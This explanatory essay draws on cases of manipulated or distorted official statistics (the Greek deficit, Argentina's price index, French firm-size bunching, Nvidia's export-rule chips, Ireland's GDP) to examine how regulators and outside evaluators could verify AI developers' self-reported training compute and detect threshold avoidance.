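Confidentiality removes most of the temptation to lie for shops and employers, but not for a finance ministry, which has a stake in the published total and supplies much of the data behind it. An AI developer that reports its training compute is in the same position.

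### Greece's deficit

In spring 2009 the Greek government forecast a deficit of 3.7% of GDP for the year, slightly above the EU's 3% limit. On 21 October, 17 days after an election, the new government raised the figure to 12.5%. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, put it at 13.6% in April 2010 and 15.4% that November.

Part of the rise was real, because tax revenue collapsed during 2009. But the European Commission reported in January 2010 that the Greek authorities had also deliberately misreported data. The national statistical service was then part of the finance ministry, so the ministry that managed the budget also employed the people who measured the deficit. Parliament made the service independent in March 2010, and Andreas Georgiou, who had spent two decades at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), took charge that August.

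Georgiou's office produced the 15.4% deficit figure. Much of the increase from the 13.6% that Eurostat published in April came from counting state-owned companies that depended on subsidies as part of the government, as EU rules require. A member of his own board accused him of inflating the deficit to justify harsher spending cuts. But Eurostat had published the April figure and Greece had signed its first bailout before he took office, which weakens the accusation. Eurostat also accepted his figures without reservation, after years of rejecting or questioning Greek data.

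Greek prosecutors charged Georgiou in 2013 with making false statements and harming the state, and put the damage at 171 billion euros. Judges dismissed the case several times and prosecutors revived it, until the courts closed it in 2019. By then an appeals court had given him a two-year suspended sentence on a separate charge of sending the figures to Eurostat without a vote by his board. He had a good defence, because the European code of practice for statisticians gives the head of the office sole responsibility for such decisions. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Greece's highest court had denied him a fair trial by refusing, without giving reasons, to refer his case to the EU's Court of Justice.

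Neither of Greece's main parties gained from an accurate deficit figure, since one had run up the deficit and the other had to cut it. Eurostat's support kept Georgiou's numbers in use, but he still ended up in court.

### Argentina's price index

Argentina's government took control of its price index by changing the staff. In January 2007 Guillermo Moreno, the commerce secretary, asked which shops the statistics office, INDEC, visited to collect prices. Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the index, refused to tell him because the law kept the names secret. The government replaced her at the end of the month, and official inflation soon fell well below the price rises shoppers saw. This saved the government money on bonds linked to the index, but understating inflation also overstated growth, which raised payments on bonds linked to growth.

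Alberto Cavallo, an Argentine doctoral student at Harvard, began recording the prices that supermarkets posted on their websites. His *Online and Official Price Indexes* (2013) compared online and official inflation in five Latin American countries between October 2007 and March 2011, using the largest supermarket in each. The two agreed closely in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela. In Argentina, online inflation was roughly 20% a year, compared with an official rate of 8%. Over three and a half years, those rates would raise prices by 89% and 31% respectively.

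Supermarket websites don't list rent, bus fares or doctors' fees, so online prices alone would be weak evidence against an official index. Cavallo's case rests on the four neighbouring countries, where the same narrow method worked. If the method missed something important about inflation, it should have failed there too.

In 2011 Moreno fined private consultancies 500,000 pesos each for publishing their own inflation estimates. Some of their clients held inflation-linked bonds, so the consultancies also had a stake in the figures. But provincial statistics offices and Cavallo's supermarket data also showed higher inflation than INDEC reported. Opposition members of Congress then published the average of the private estimates under their own names, because parliamentary immunity protected them from fines.

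The IMF censured Argentina for inaccurate data in February 2013, the first time it had censured any member for this reason. The government introduced a new index a year later. After an election brought in a new government, INDEC stopped publishing the index while it rebuilt its methods. The IMF lifted the censure in November 2016, almost ten years after Bevacqua lost her job.

### The dismissal at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics

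Every month the Bureau asks about 121,000 businesses and public agencies how many people they pay. Some answer late, so it publishes a first estimate and revises it over the next two months. On 1 August 2025 it reported that employers had added 73,000 jobs in July, and cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. President Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. He said she had rigged the figures to make him look bad, and offered no evidence.

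The commissioner does not calculate the estimate and sees it only after her staff have finished. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the post in his first term, called the dismissal groundless. Trump had better grounds to complain about the survey's quality. Under 45% of the employers in the survey were responding, compared with about 60% before the pandemic, and the revisions were large. Those problems are a reason to pay for a better survey rather than to dismiss the commissioner.

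The Bureau can use a second source to check whether its figures were biased against the president. Nearly all employers file tax returns for unemployment insurance, and once a year the Bureau corrects its survey against them. An employer who invented jobs on those returns would pay more tax. The February 2026 correction showed that the survey had overstated employment in March 2025 by about 860,000, and it cut job growth for all of 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. The original monthly figures had therefore overstated job growth in Trump's first year back in office.

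Trump first nominated E. J. Antoni, chief economist at the Heritage Foundation, to replace McEntarfer. Antoni had suggested suspending the monthly jobs report. The White House withdrew the nomination at the end of September 2025, and in January 2026 Trump chose Brett Matsumoto, a Bureau economist who was working at the White House. McEntarfer's deputy ran the Bureau in the meantime, and its unwelcome correction in February is good evidence that the staff kept working as before. The dismissal still did harm, because some readers will reasonably wonder, when the Bureau next reports a strong month, whether its head was afraid to report a weak one.

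### Self-reported training compute

Training compute has no equivalent of tax returns. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU's AI Act, President Biden's revoked executive order and Britain's voluntary testing arrangements. All three depend on figures that companies report about themselves. None of the three governments has set up an independent technical way to confirm that a total is accurate or that a company has disclosed all its training runs.

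Regulators in the EU and California can act on a miscounted compute total only if someone notices the mistake. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or 15 million euros if that is more, for supplying incorrect information. California's SB 53 doesn't require developers to submit a total. Each developer works out for itself whether it has passed 10^26 operations, and if it wrongly decides that it hasn't, it breaks the law by failing to publish its safety documents. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.02% of annual revenue for a company earning $5 billion.

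Ansari lists records that could help check reported compute. Cloud companies that rent out chips already log chip-hours, chip types and power use for billing. These records would expose a large understatement but not a small one, as a rough calculation for Llama 3.1 405B shows. Its chips could have performed 1.1 × 10^26 operations at full speed. If Meta had reported 9 × 10^24, just under the European threshold, the chips would have had to run at 8% of peak speed, which is implausibly low. If it had reported 3 × 10^25 instead of 3.8 × 10^25, they would have run at 27% instead of 35%, which is plausible.

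Meta trained the model in its own data centres, though, so no cloud company had billing records for it. Ansari regards the main weaknesses of billing records as their failure to cover in-house training and the ability of developers to split a run between several providers.

Software can recognise AI training from a cluster's power and network use with 95% accuracy when nobody is trying to hide it, but researchers haven't systematically tested it against someone who is. Electricity meters can reveal a large cluster but can't distinguish AI training from climate modelling. The best solution would be a tamper-proof counter on each chip. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and anyone who controls the chip's firmware can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another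 four years to become widespread.

### What an outside estimate can catch

Until then, the main second source is Epoch AI. If a developer has published the number of parameters and training tokens, Epoch AI multiplies them, as the Commission's architecture method does. If not, it looks for the number of chips and the length of the training run. It infers compute from test scores only when neither set of figures is available.

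Suppose outsiders learn that a company trained a model on 100,000 H100 chips for "about three months". If that means 70 days at 30% utilisation, the total is 1.8 × 10^26 operations. If it means 110 days at 50%, the total is 4.7 × 10^26. Both are above the Californian threshold of 10^26, so the uncertainty doesn't affect whether the model crosses it. But if the company used only half the chips for this model, the range becomes 0.9 to 2.4 × 10^26, and outsiders can't tell whether the law applies.

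Inferring a model's compute from its test scores has a more systematic fault, because the more efficient a developer's methods are, the more this approach overestimates the compute. Suppose models with known compute suggest that a certain score takes 2 × 10^26 operations. A developer whose methods are three times as efficient gets the same score with about 0.7 × 10^26, so the estimate is three times too high.

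That may be why public estimates of Anthropic's compute had typically been too high, as Kaplan wrote. He did not publish the true totals, so outsiders can't tell which estimates were wrong or by how much. A later LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), reports a clarification on X that the totals below 10^26 include reinforcement learning, and quotes Anthropic's remark that many models used "considerably less". Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that "most" of the models leaves room for the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, to have used more.

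backslashN worries that international agreements which rely on monitoring large computing clusters will fail if strong models don't need large clusters. A run of 3 × 10^25 needs only about 3,000 chips for four months, and many more organisations own 3,000 chips than own 30,000. The worry is justified if Anthropic's methods spread, which they may not do for some time, because the company keeps them secret.

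Anthropic has an interest in low figures, but its claim has some independent support. METR spent part of the autumn examining the company's internal data and received figures on training compute, according to a list quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the reason for Anthropic's recent acceleration. That is consistent with the company's gains coming from better methods. But the finding concerns the growth of compute, not its level, so it does not confirm that any particular model used less than 10^26.

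Cavallo had a much easier job than Epoch AI. He could read the same price tags that INDEC's staff were supposed to be reading, while Epoch AI can only see the results of a training run. Epoch AI also can't estimate anything for a model that outsiders haven't heard of. The public learned of Anthropic's three unreleased models only when the company put them on a chart, about four months after the first model's internal date.

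### What evaluators can see and publish

An evaluator with inside access can catch problems that outside estimates would miss. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report, in which the company argued that the danger from AI automating research was very low. Anthropic based this argument partly on a survey of its staff. According to the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR's materials included a non-public supplement with the survey questions and details of the follow-up interviews. METR found that Anthropic had counted one person's missing answer to a question as a "no". It also thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, mainly because of evidence that had appeared since the report, but judged the evidence in the report inadequate to establish it.

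The terms of outside reviews have varied. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any passage but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments. Readers can be fairly comfortable with the result, but only because METR disclosed these terms. If Anthropic had used its veto, nobody outside would have known the review existed.

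METR had better access for the November assessment. Brinsa writes that from 12 August to 29 October Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and time with researchers. METR didn't ask to use the unreleased models and wasn't given access to them. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR controlled its own methods and conclusions and could tell readers whether a finding depended on redacted evidence.

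Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. Scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, but other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Readers can check only part of the evidence, because what METR found most informative is mostly redacted. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

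Anthropic's stated reason, that the details could help competitors, is a fair concern, especially for a company that wants the industry to slow down. But a company that only wanted to protect its profits would give the same reason, and outsiders can't tell which motive Anthropic has. It could probably have given some of the evidence to a government office bound by secrecy. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full report. A statistical office would not need a subpoena if it had the legal power, which METR lacks, to require companies to submit data.

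Small differences between the private and public versions of a figure can matter. Brinsa reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two, and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording matched the central estimate but left out the uncertainty. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

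### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), on 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees denying that they had mishandled anything.

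OpenAI responded the next day that an investigation had found the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company gave no further details.

Korbak said OpenAI had told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face hack. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. All three feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals was making former colleagues afraid to speak.

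Nobody outside OpenAI can check which account is right, because the company hasn't said what information it means. Both could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality policy in good faith and a company can enforce the policy more strictly when the information is embarrassing. OpenAI accuses the researchers of mishandling information, and Chan's report contains no claim that they told METR anything false. Georgiou was also convicted for how he had sent his figures, after courts had repeatedly declined to try him for falsifying them.

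SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety incidents if they take certain concerns to California's Attorney General, federal authorities or their own managers, but not if they take them to outside evaluators. Protecting employees who speak to evaluators the company has invited in would be a modest change, because the company could still forbid staff to give secrets to anyone else. The state also wouldn't have to decide who was right in October.

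### The auditors due by the end of 2026

Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have promised to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Reuters reported the date in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The promise comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that the companies signed in September. The minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start work before the standards they should check against are settled.

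In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access", and that SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture would also act as evaluators. The company wants its evaluators to be expert and independent, meaning they hold no equity in it and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture and Anthropic have been business partners since 2025. A partnership that brings in a small part of Accenture's revenue does not make it dependent on Anthropic, but the relationship is close enough that Accenture should publish what the partnership is worth.

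Few people have both qualities. According to the Carnegie report by Ziosi and others on how to enforce SB 53, one member of its writing group has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer now works at the California office that receives incident reports. These moves don't mean anything improper happened, but in a field this small, an auditor's next job may well be with a company they have audited, as has long been true of accountants.

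Auditors also need a definite claim to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is ahead of the science, because companies don't yet make standard safety claims that somebody could show to be true or false. She is right about safety, but companies can make such a claim about training compute, such as "this model used 8 × 10^25 operations under the Commission's rule". Regulators could start with compute while researchers work on the harder questions.

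### Logging every chip-hour

When Anthropic published its compute shares in September 2026, it warned that the shares would change if companies agreed to slow down. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) explains how to produce such a figure so that an auditor could check it. Dean and Larsen designed the method to verify an agreement to move chips from improving AI to other uses.

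Each company would log every job that runs on its chips, recording the job's owner, chip type, time and chip-hours. For research jobs, it would also record the code, the data and links to any other jobs they started. Staff and AI classifiers would then sort the jobs by whether they make AI more capable. In Dean and Larsen's example, 64% of compute goes to research on capabilities and another 2% serves customers whose conversations the company later trains on. The company would publish such a breakdown every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check it.

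Companies would also describe perhaps 30 projects that they had classed as unrelated to capabilities, drawn at random in proportion to compute. If hidden capabilities work used a tenth of the compute in that category, the chance of drawing at least one hidden project would be 1 − 0.9^30, or 96%. If it used only a fiftieth, the chance would fall to 45%, but a company that kept hiding the work would face a new draw every two weeks. The sample helps only if readers can recognise capabilities work from the company's own description.

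Dean and Larsen think the most worrying loopholes are that a company could use compute elsewhere or put capabilities work in the wrong category. Both can happen without anyone deliberately lying. They admit that they have no crisp definition of capabilities work, and that their basic method isn't strong enough against a company determined to cheat. They think auditors could hold the error to about 6% with further measures. They also have an interest, because they want AI development to slow down and these audits are a tool for doing that. But anyone who opposes a slowdown should still prefer an accurate breakdown.

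An auditor could also use the same log to apply compute thresholds, by following the pointers from a finished model back to the jobs that generated its synthetic data and converting the chip-hours into operations under whichever counting rule applied. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first publish the breakdown in the safety framework that SB 53 already requires, and later in their financial disclosures, where executives face liability for false statements.

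### Judging a reported figure

A reader who meets a new figure for compute, capability or inflation can learn a lot from five checks.

| Check | Reassuring | Worrying |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The people who recorded the data gain nothing from the result | One interested party supplied the whole figure |
| Method | A written rule and enough detail to repeat the calculation | A bound or a total with no explanation |
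| Independence | The checker chooses what to examine and publish | The company or ministry can veto, redact or dismiss |
| Second source | Someone collected similar data for another purpose, and it agrees | The only other estimates start from the same figure |
| Dissent | Staff who disputed a figure kept their jobs | Staff have lost their jobs or faced prosecution after a dispute |

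## Telling avoidance from real change

An accurate figure can pass all five of those checks and still mislead, because companies can lawfully change what they do to get the number they want. Economists look for this by checking for bunching, an unusual number of cases just on the favourable side of a threshold.

### French companies with 49 employees

When French companies reach 50 employees, they must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, form a health and safety committee and share profits with staff. Large-scale redundancies also become more expensive. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) used the workforce figures on French firms' tax returns to study how companies respond.

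In most countries the number of firms falls smoothly as size increases. Among the 41,067 French manufacturers in the main sample, from 2000, a smooth decline would mean about 4% fewer firms with 50 employees than with 49. Instead the number drops sharply at 50 and stays lower than expected until about 59. The rules hold an estimated 2.9% of firms at 49 employees. Firms also tend to stay at that size. Of those with 49 employees, 12% had exactly 49 again the next year, compared with 4% of those with 47 and 2% of those with 52.

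They calculate that the duties cost companies as much as a 2.3% tax on labour, and that the total loss is 3.4% of GDP. If French wages could fall freely to offset the cost, the loss would be 1.3%, but the minimum wage and union agreements hold wages up, so unemployment rises instead. Their *Size-based regulations and firm growth* (2017) adds that these losses don't show the rules are excessive, because the estimates leave out the benefits.

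*Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) recounted employees from payroll records, which companies can't easily alter, and the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of firms reporting too few staff on their tax returns rose from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. The share with a works council rose from around 25% to 60% when reported size passed 49, but hardly changed when actual size did. Firms that under-reported grew about as fast as those that didn't.

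Much of the famous spike therefore reflected how companies reported their size rather than their actual size. The 3.4% estimate is probably too high as well, because the calculation assumes that companies above the threshold obey the rules. Garicano and colleagues partly answer this objection by noting that their estimate depends mainly on the shortage of firms at all sizes above the threshold, and that payroll data give a similar result. French employers who complained about the threshold were right that it mattered to them, but the evidence that it limited their companies' growth is weaker than it first looked.

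Bunching at a threshold shows that people care about it, but it takes a second source to show whether they changed their behaviour or only what they reported. A stronger test is to move the threshold. Until 1990, France required profit-sharing only from firms with more than 100 employees. *The Effects of Mandatory Profit Sharing on Workers and Firms* found significant bunching at 100, which disappeared completely after the government lowered the threshold to 50. It is hard to explain this by anything other than the rule.

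### Chips built to fit the limits

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, began requiring a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) applied this requirement to chips that reached both a performance limit and a data-transfer limit. The performance limit was a score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number. The data-transfer limit, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*, was 600 gigabytes per second on and off the chip, which was exactly the rate of Nvidia's A100.

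Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 that kept the same arithmetic speed but had the links between chips slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. BIS concluded that such chips offered "nearly comparable" training ability, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. BIS was probably right, since DeepSeek later trained V3 on 2,048 H800s.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the link speed criterion and defined performance more precisely, as total processing performance. It also added performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. BIS described this as a way to pre-empt future workarounds. A buyer could otherwise replace one restricted chip with several small, efficient ones. The new rule required a licence for any data-centre chip with a total processing performance of at least 1,600 and a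 performance density of at least 5.92. A chip scoring 2,000 on 300 square millimetres would therefore need a licence because its density is 6.7, even though its score is far below the 4,800 threshold.

| Nvidia chip | Total processing performance | Link speed (GB/s) | Density | Licence under 2022 rule? | Licence under 2023 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
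| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

Officials told Export Compliance Daily that the density threshold would capture the A800 and H800. But that threshold wasn't needed for either chip, because both score above 4,800 and only their slow links had kept them out of the 2022 rule.

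The H20, which Nvidia built for China after the 2023 change, fits the rules even more closely. Below the full limits, BIS had set a lower tier in which a company must notify the government before shipping to China and wait for clearance. A data-centre chip enters that tier at a score of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or at a score of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. The H20's score is 1.3% below the 2,400 threshold, and its density is 9% below the 3.2 threshold. Nvidia took the H100's design and disabled about 85% of its arithmetic capacity. It also restored the links to 900 gigabytes per second, because BIS no longer counted link speed.

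No statistical test is needed to identify Nvidia's chips as avoidance, because they appeared after each rule, changed in exactly the respect that the rule measured, and sold only where the rule applied. Nvidia was also open about building them to comply, and it broke no law. Whether the limits worked is a separate question. The H20 is far worse than the H100 for training, which is what BIS wanted. But it has more memory than the H100 and reads it faster, which often matters more for running a finished model, and none of the 2023 limits counted memory. In April 2025 the government responded by requiring a licence for the H20 and any chip that matched its memory or link speeds, but it relented that summer.

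Industry had some say in the definitions. In WTTL's *Thea Kendler discusses the Oct 17th rules*, Kendler, the Commerce official responsible, credits a technical advisory committee with "tremendous help" in defining total processing performance. Such committees include company representatives. The definition is good, and it covered Nvidia's chips.

By late 2026, the limits mattered less than the licences. President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which scores about 15,800, more than six times the H20's score. A January 2026 rule opened the way for chips that score under 21,000 and have memory speeds below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both limits, with a memory speed of 4,800. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to speed up approvals.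 Nvidia has nevertheless stopped selling AI chips to China, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

Companies can also get around the limits by using chips located abroad. CSET pointed out in 2023 that Chinese companies could still rent restricted chips from cloud providers. In 2026 the Commerce Department addressed this with a rule on sales to third-party data centres abroad (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). A chip's score doesn't depend on who uses it, so no limit on chip design could have closed that gap.

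### Eighteen models below the line

Avoidance is harder to identify with training compute because developers don't market models as designed for a particular jurisdiction's rules, such as California's. An observer would have to look for bunching, meaning more models just below a threshold and fewer just above it than past trends suggest. For example, past trends might suggest ten models on each side, while the actual count is 18 below and 3 above.

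If each of those 21 models had an even chance of landing on either side of the line, 18 or more would land below it about once in 1,300 tries. That figure depends on the even chance, which came from a forecast. Small models usually outnumber large ones, so the true share below the line might be higher.

| Share of models expected below the line | Chance of 18 or more out of 21 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 1,300 |
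| 60% | 1 in 91 |
| 70% | 1 in 12 |

The French economists could estimate the expected share from tens of thousands of firms on either side of the line. There are far fewer AI models, and their typical size changes every year. An observer who chooses what counts as "just below" after seeing the data can also make almost any pattern look like bunching.

Suppose developers release a dozen frontier models a year and four of them are near the threshold. If each is equally likely to fall on either side, all four will fall below it by chance one year in 16. Now suppose half the developers who would have ended up just above the threshold hold back, so that three quarters of the nearby models end up below it. An observer would need about 23 nearby models to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. At four a year, that takes nearly six years, and both the models and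 the law will have changed by then.

Outside estimates make avoidance even harder to detect. Garicano and colleagues show that the bulge in their French firm-size curve is still visible when reported sizes contain random errors of typically about 15%, but almost disappears when the typical error is about 50%. Epoch AI's estimates from test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which would hide a cluster of models within 10% of the threshold. Regulators would need the developers' own totals, which are reported by the same companies suspected of avoidance.

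### Better methods or avoidance

A model can also fall below a threshold for reasons unrelated to the law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which preceded SB 53, warned that better algorithms would quickly make compute thresholds outdated, and that developers were shifting compute from training to inference (running a finished model).

The same changes also appear on lists of ways to get around a threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on how a developer can reach frontier ability with less counted compute. Broadly, the developer builds on existing models or uses more compute when the model runs. *Beyond Training* finds that every existing regime attaches its duties to training compute and none to inference. A company that moves compute from training to inference may be avoiding the law or following the market, and its counted total will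 be the same in either case.

Other data could separate the two explanations.

| Evidence | Avoidance predicts | Better methods predict |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the line | A crowd just below it | Models spread well below it |
| Timing | A change once developers know the rule is coming | A change when new methods arrive |
| Itemised compute | Counted items shrink while exempt ones grow | Less compute of every kind for the same ability |
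| Developers outside the law | No change | The same change |
| A move in the line | The crowd moves with it | Nothing happens |

On this evidence, Anthropic's many Claude models below 10^26 don't look like avoidance. The company says many were well below the threshold, and a company trying to avoid it would have little reason to go that far. Anthropic also had little to gain compared with Nvidia, which stood to lose a national market. Keeping a model below 10^26 mainly spares a developer a safety report, which Anthropic publishes anyway. However, nobody outside the company can check how far below the threshold the models were, and the count may include small, cheap models that would never have come near it.

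An itemised report would be the most useful of these data because it could be collected now, from a single developer. Suppose a model's counted compute falls from 1.1 to 0.9 × 10^26 operations in a year, while the compute used to generate synthetic data, which California may not count, rises from 0.1 to 0.4 × 10^26. The total has risen from 1.2 to 1.3 × 10^26, so better methods can't explain the fall in the counted part. This wouldn't prove intent, since synthetic data might have become more useful, but it would be a good reason to ask the developer about the change.

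### Ireland's 26% growth

A company's intent matters much less for deciding whether a statistic is still useful than for deciding whether to blame the company. For example, in July 2016 Ireland's Central Statistics Office announced that GDP had grown by 26.3% in 2015, after an early estimate of 7.8%. RTÉ (2016), the national broadcaster, reported that much of the rise came from aircraft purchases, corporate restructuring and companies moving assets to Ireland, with no significant increase in jobs.

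The companies had really moved the assets, mostly for tax reasons, and had reported them correctly. Eurostat sent people to Dublin and verified the results. The CSO's *Ireland's Economic Growth Figures* (2016) notes that the office had to follow international rules. The office could not name the companies for confidentiality reasons, but the economist Seamus Coffey later traced most of the jump in GDP to Apple.

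The government stood to gain from the higher GDP figure. Its estimate of public debt for 2016 fell from 88% of GDP to 80%, according to MerrionStreet's *Significant GNP increase in 2015* (2016), although nobody had repaid anything extra. But Ireland's payments to the EU depend partly on its national income, so the higher figure also cost it money. A minister told the Irish parliament that the figures "measure what they are supposed to measure" but were much less useful for judging living standards than they would be in other countries (Oireachtas, 2016).

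Gross national income (GNI), the existing alternative, didn't solve the problem. Suppose a foreign company moves patents to Ireland that each year earn €10 billion and lose €8 billion in value as they age. GDP counts the whole €10 billion. GNI subtracts the profit that belongs to foreign owners, but profit is calculated after depreciation, so it subtracts only €2 billion. The other €8 billion stays in Irish national income, though no Irish resident receives it.

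In September 2016 the CSO convened a review group chaired by Philip Lane, the governor of the central bank. RTÉ reported the group's 13 recommendations, the most important of which was a modified GNI, written GNI*. GNI* excludes depreciation on foreign-owned patents and leased aircraft (€8 billion in the example) and the retained profits of companies that have moved their headquarters to Ireland but belong to foreign investors.

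In 2016, Ireland's GDP was about €276 billion and its GNI* about €189 billion, so public debt of about €201 billion was 73% of GDP but 106% of GNI*. The Central Statistics Office kept publishing GDP because other countries and EU law use it, and added GNI* for people who want to know about Ireland itself.

Other countries don't calculate GNI*, so it is little use for comparing countries, and the EU's debt and deficit rules still refer to GDP. GNI* also removes only the distortions that the review group knew about.

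### A companion figure for compute

The closest AI equivalent of GNI* would be a second figure, published beside training compute, that adjusts each total for better methods. If a developer now needs a third of the operations needed in 2023 for the same result, a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations would also be listed at 1.8 × 10^26 in 2023 terms, above California's threshold instead of below it. Done honestly, the adjustment would show that a smaller total needn't mean a weaker model, without implying that any developer had avoided the threshold.

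Someone would have to measure that factor of three, and at present only the developer can, by training comparable models with old and new methods. The CSO could make its adjustments because its Large Cases Unit collects detailed data from the biggest multinationals and works with them to record their Irish activities correctly. No regulator has anything similar for AI. A developer left to calculate its own factor would have a strong incentive to choose a low one.

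A simpler companion test would ignore methods and measure the model's performance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of tests. The Frontier Model Forum similarly includes models that outperform every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. Outsiders can apply either definition to a released model without knowing its compute.

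Suppose a regulator published both a compute figure and a companion capability figure, and a model used 6 × 10^25 operations but performed as well as the best model of eight months earlier. The compute figure would put the model outside California's law, while the capability figure would put it at the frontier. This disagreement would help the regulator decide which models to examine, but it would arise whether the developer was avoiding the threshold or had found a better way to train.

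The test-based figure would share the problems of capability tests and moving thresholds, and the state of the art is hard to identify when laboratories keep their strongest models private. These are good reasons not to replace the compute threshold with the test-based figure, but weaker reasons not to publish both, because a developer that wanted to mislead would then have to keep both numbers low, and low test scores hurt sales.

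## Revising a measure that laws and contracts rely on

Publishing a companion figure is easy because the original stays the same, but correcting the original is harder once it determines what people owe each other. Suppose £10 billion of bonds pay interest and principal linked to a price index, and statisticians discover that the index rises one percentage point too fast each year. Fixing it costs the bondholders about £100 million in the first year and saves the borrower the same amount. Before anyone issued the bonds, the same correction would have interested only specialists. More contracts come to depend on the error the longer statisticians wait to correct it.

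### Britain's Retail Prices Index

The British government made the Retail Prices Index (RPI) its official measure of inflation in 1956. According to the judgment in *BT Pension Scheme Trustees Limited v UK Statistics Authority* (Holgate, 2022), the index set payments on inflation-linked gilts (government bonds) from 1981. It was also used to set many private pensions, rail fares, interest on student loans and some tax thresholds.

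The flaw is in how the RPI averages prices at the lowest level. Surveys show how much households spend on shirts but not on each kind of shirt, so statisticians average the price changes of individual shirts without weights. For many goods the RPI uses a simple average, known as the Carli formula. The newer Consumer Prices Index (CPI) mostly uses a geometric average, which, as the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS) notes, William Stanley Jevons proposed in an 1863 essay on gold prices. Suppose one shirt doubles in price, a ratio of 2, and another halves, a ratio of 0.5:

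Carli = (2 + 0.5) / 2 = 1.25

Jevons = √(2 × 0.5) = 1

If one price doubles and another halves, the Carli index shows 25% inflation and the Jevons index shows none. If both prices then return to where they started and the statisticians make a fresh comparison, Carli shows another 25%, so it has risen by 56% in total even though neither price has changed overall.

Carli still has a reasonable defence. If both shirts cost £10 at first, somebody who buys one of each pays £20 before the change and £25 after it, exactly the 25% rise that Carli gives. Jevons suits a shopper who switches towards whatever has become cheaper. The Office for National Statistics, which compiles the index, accepts that no straightforward test identifies the best formula, but points out that Carli can never give a lower figure than Jevons for the same goods (ONS, 2018).

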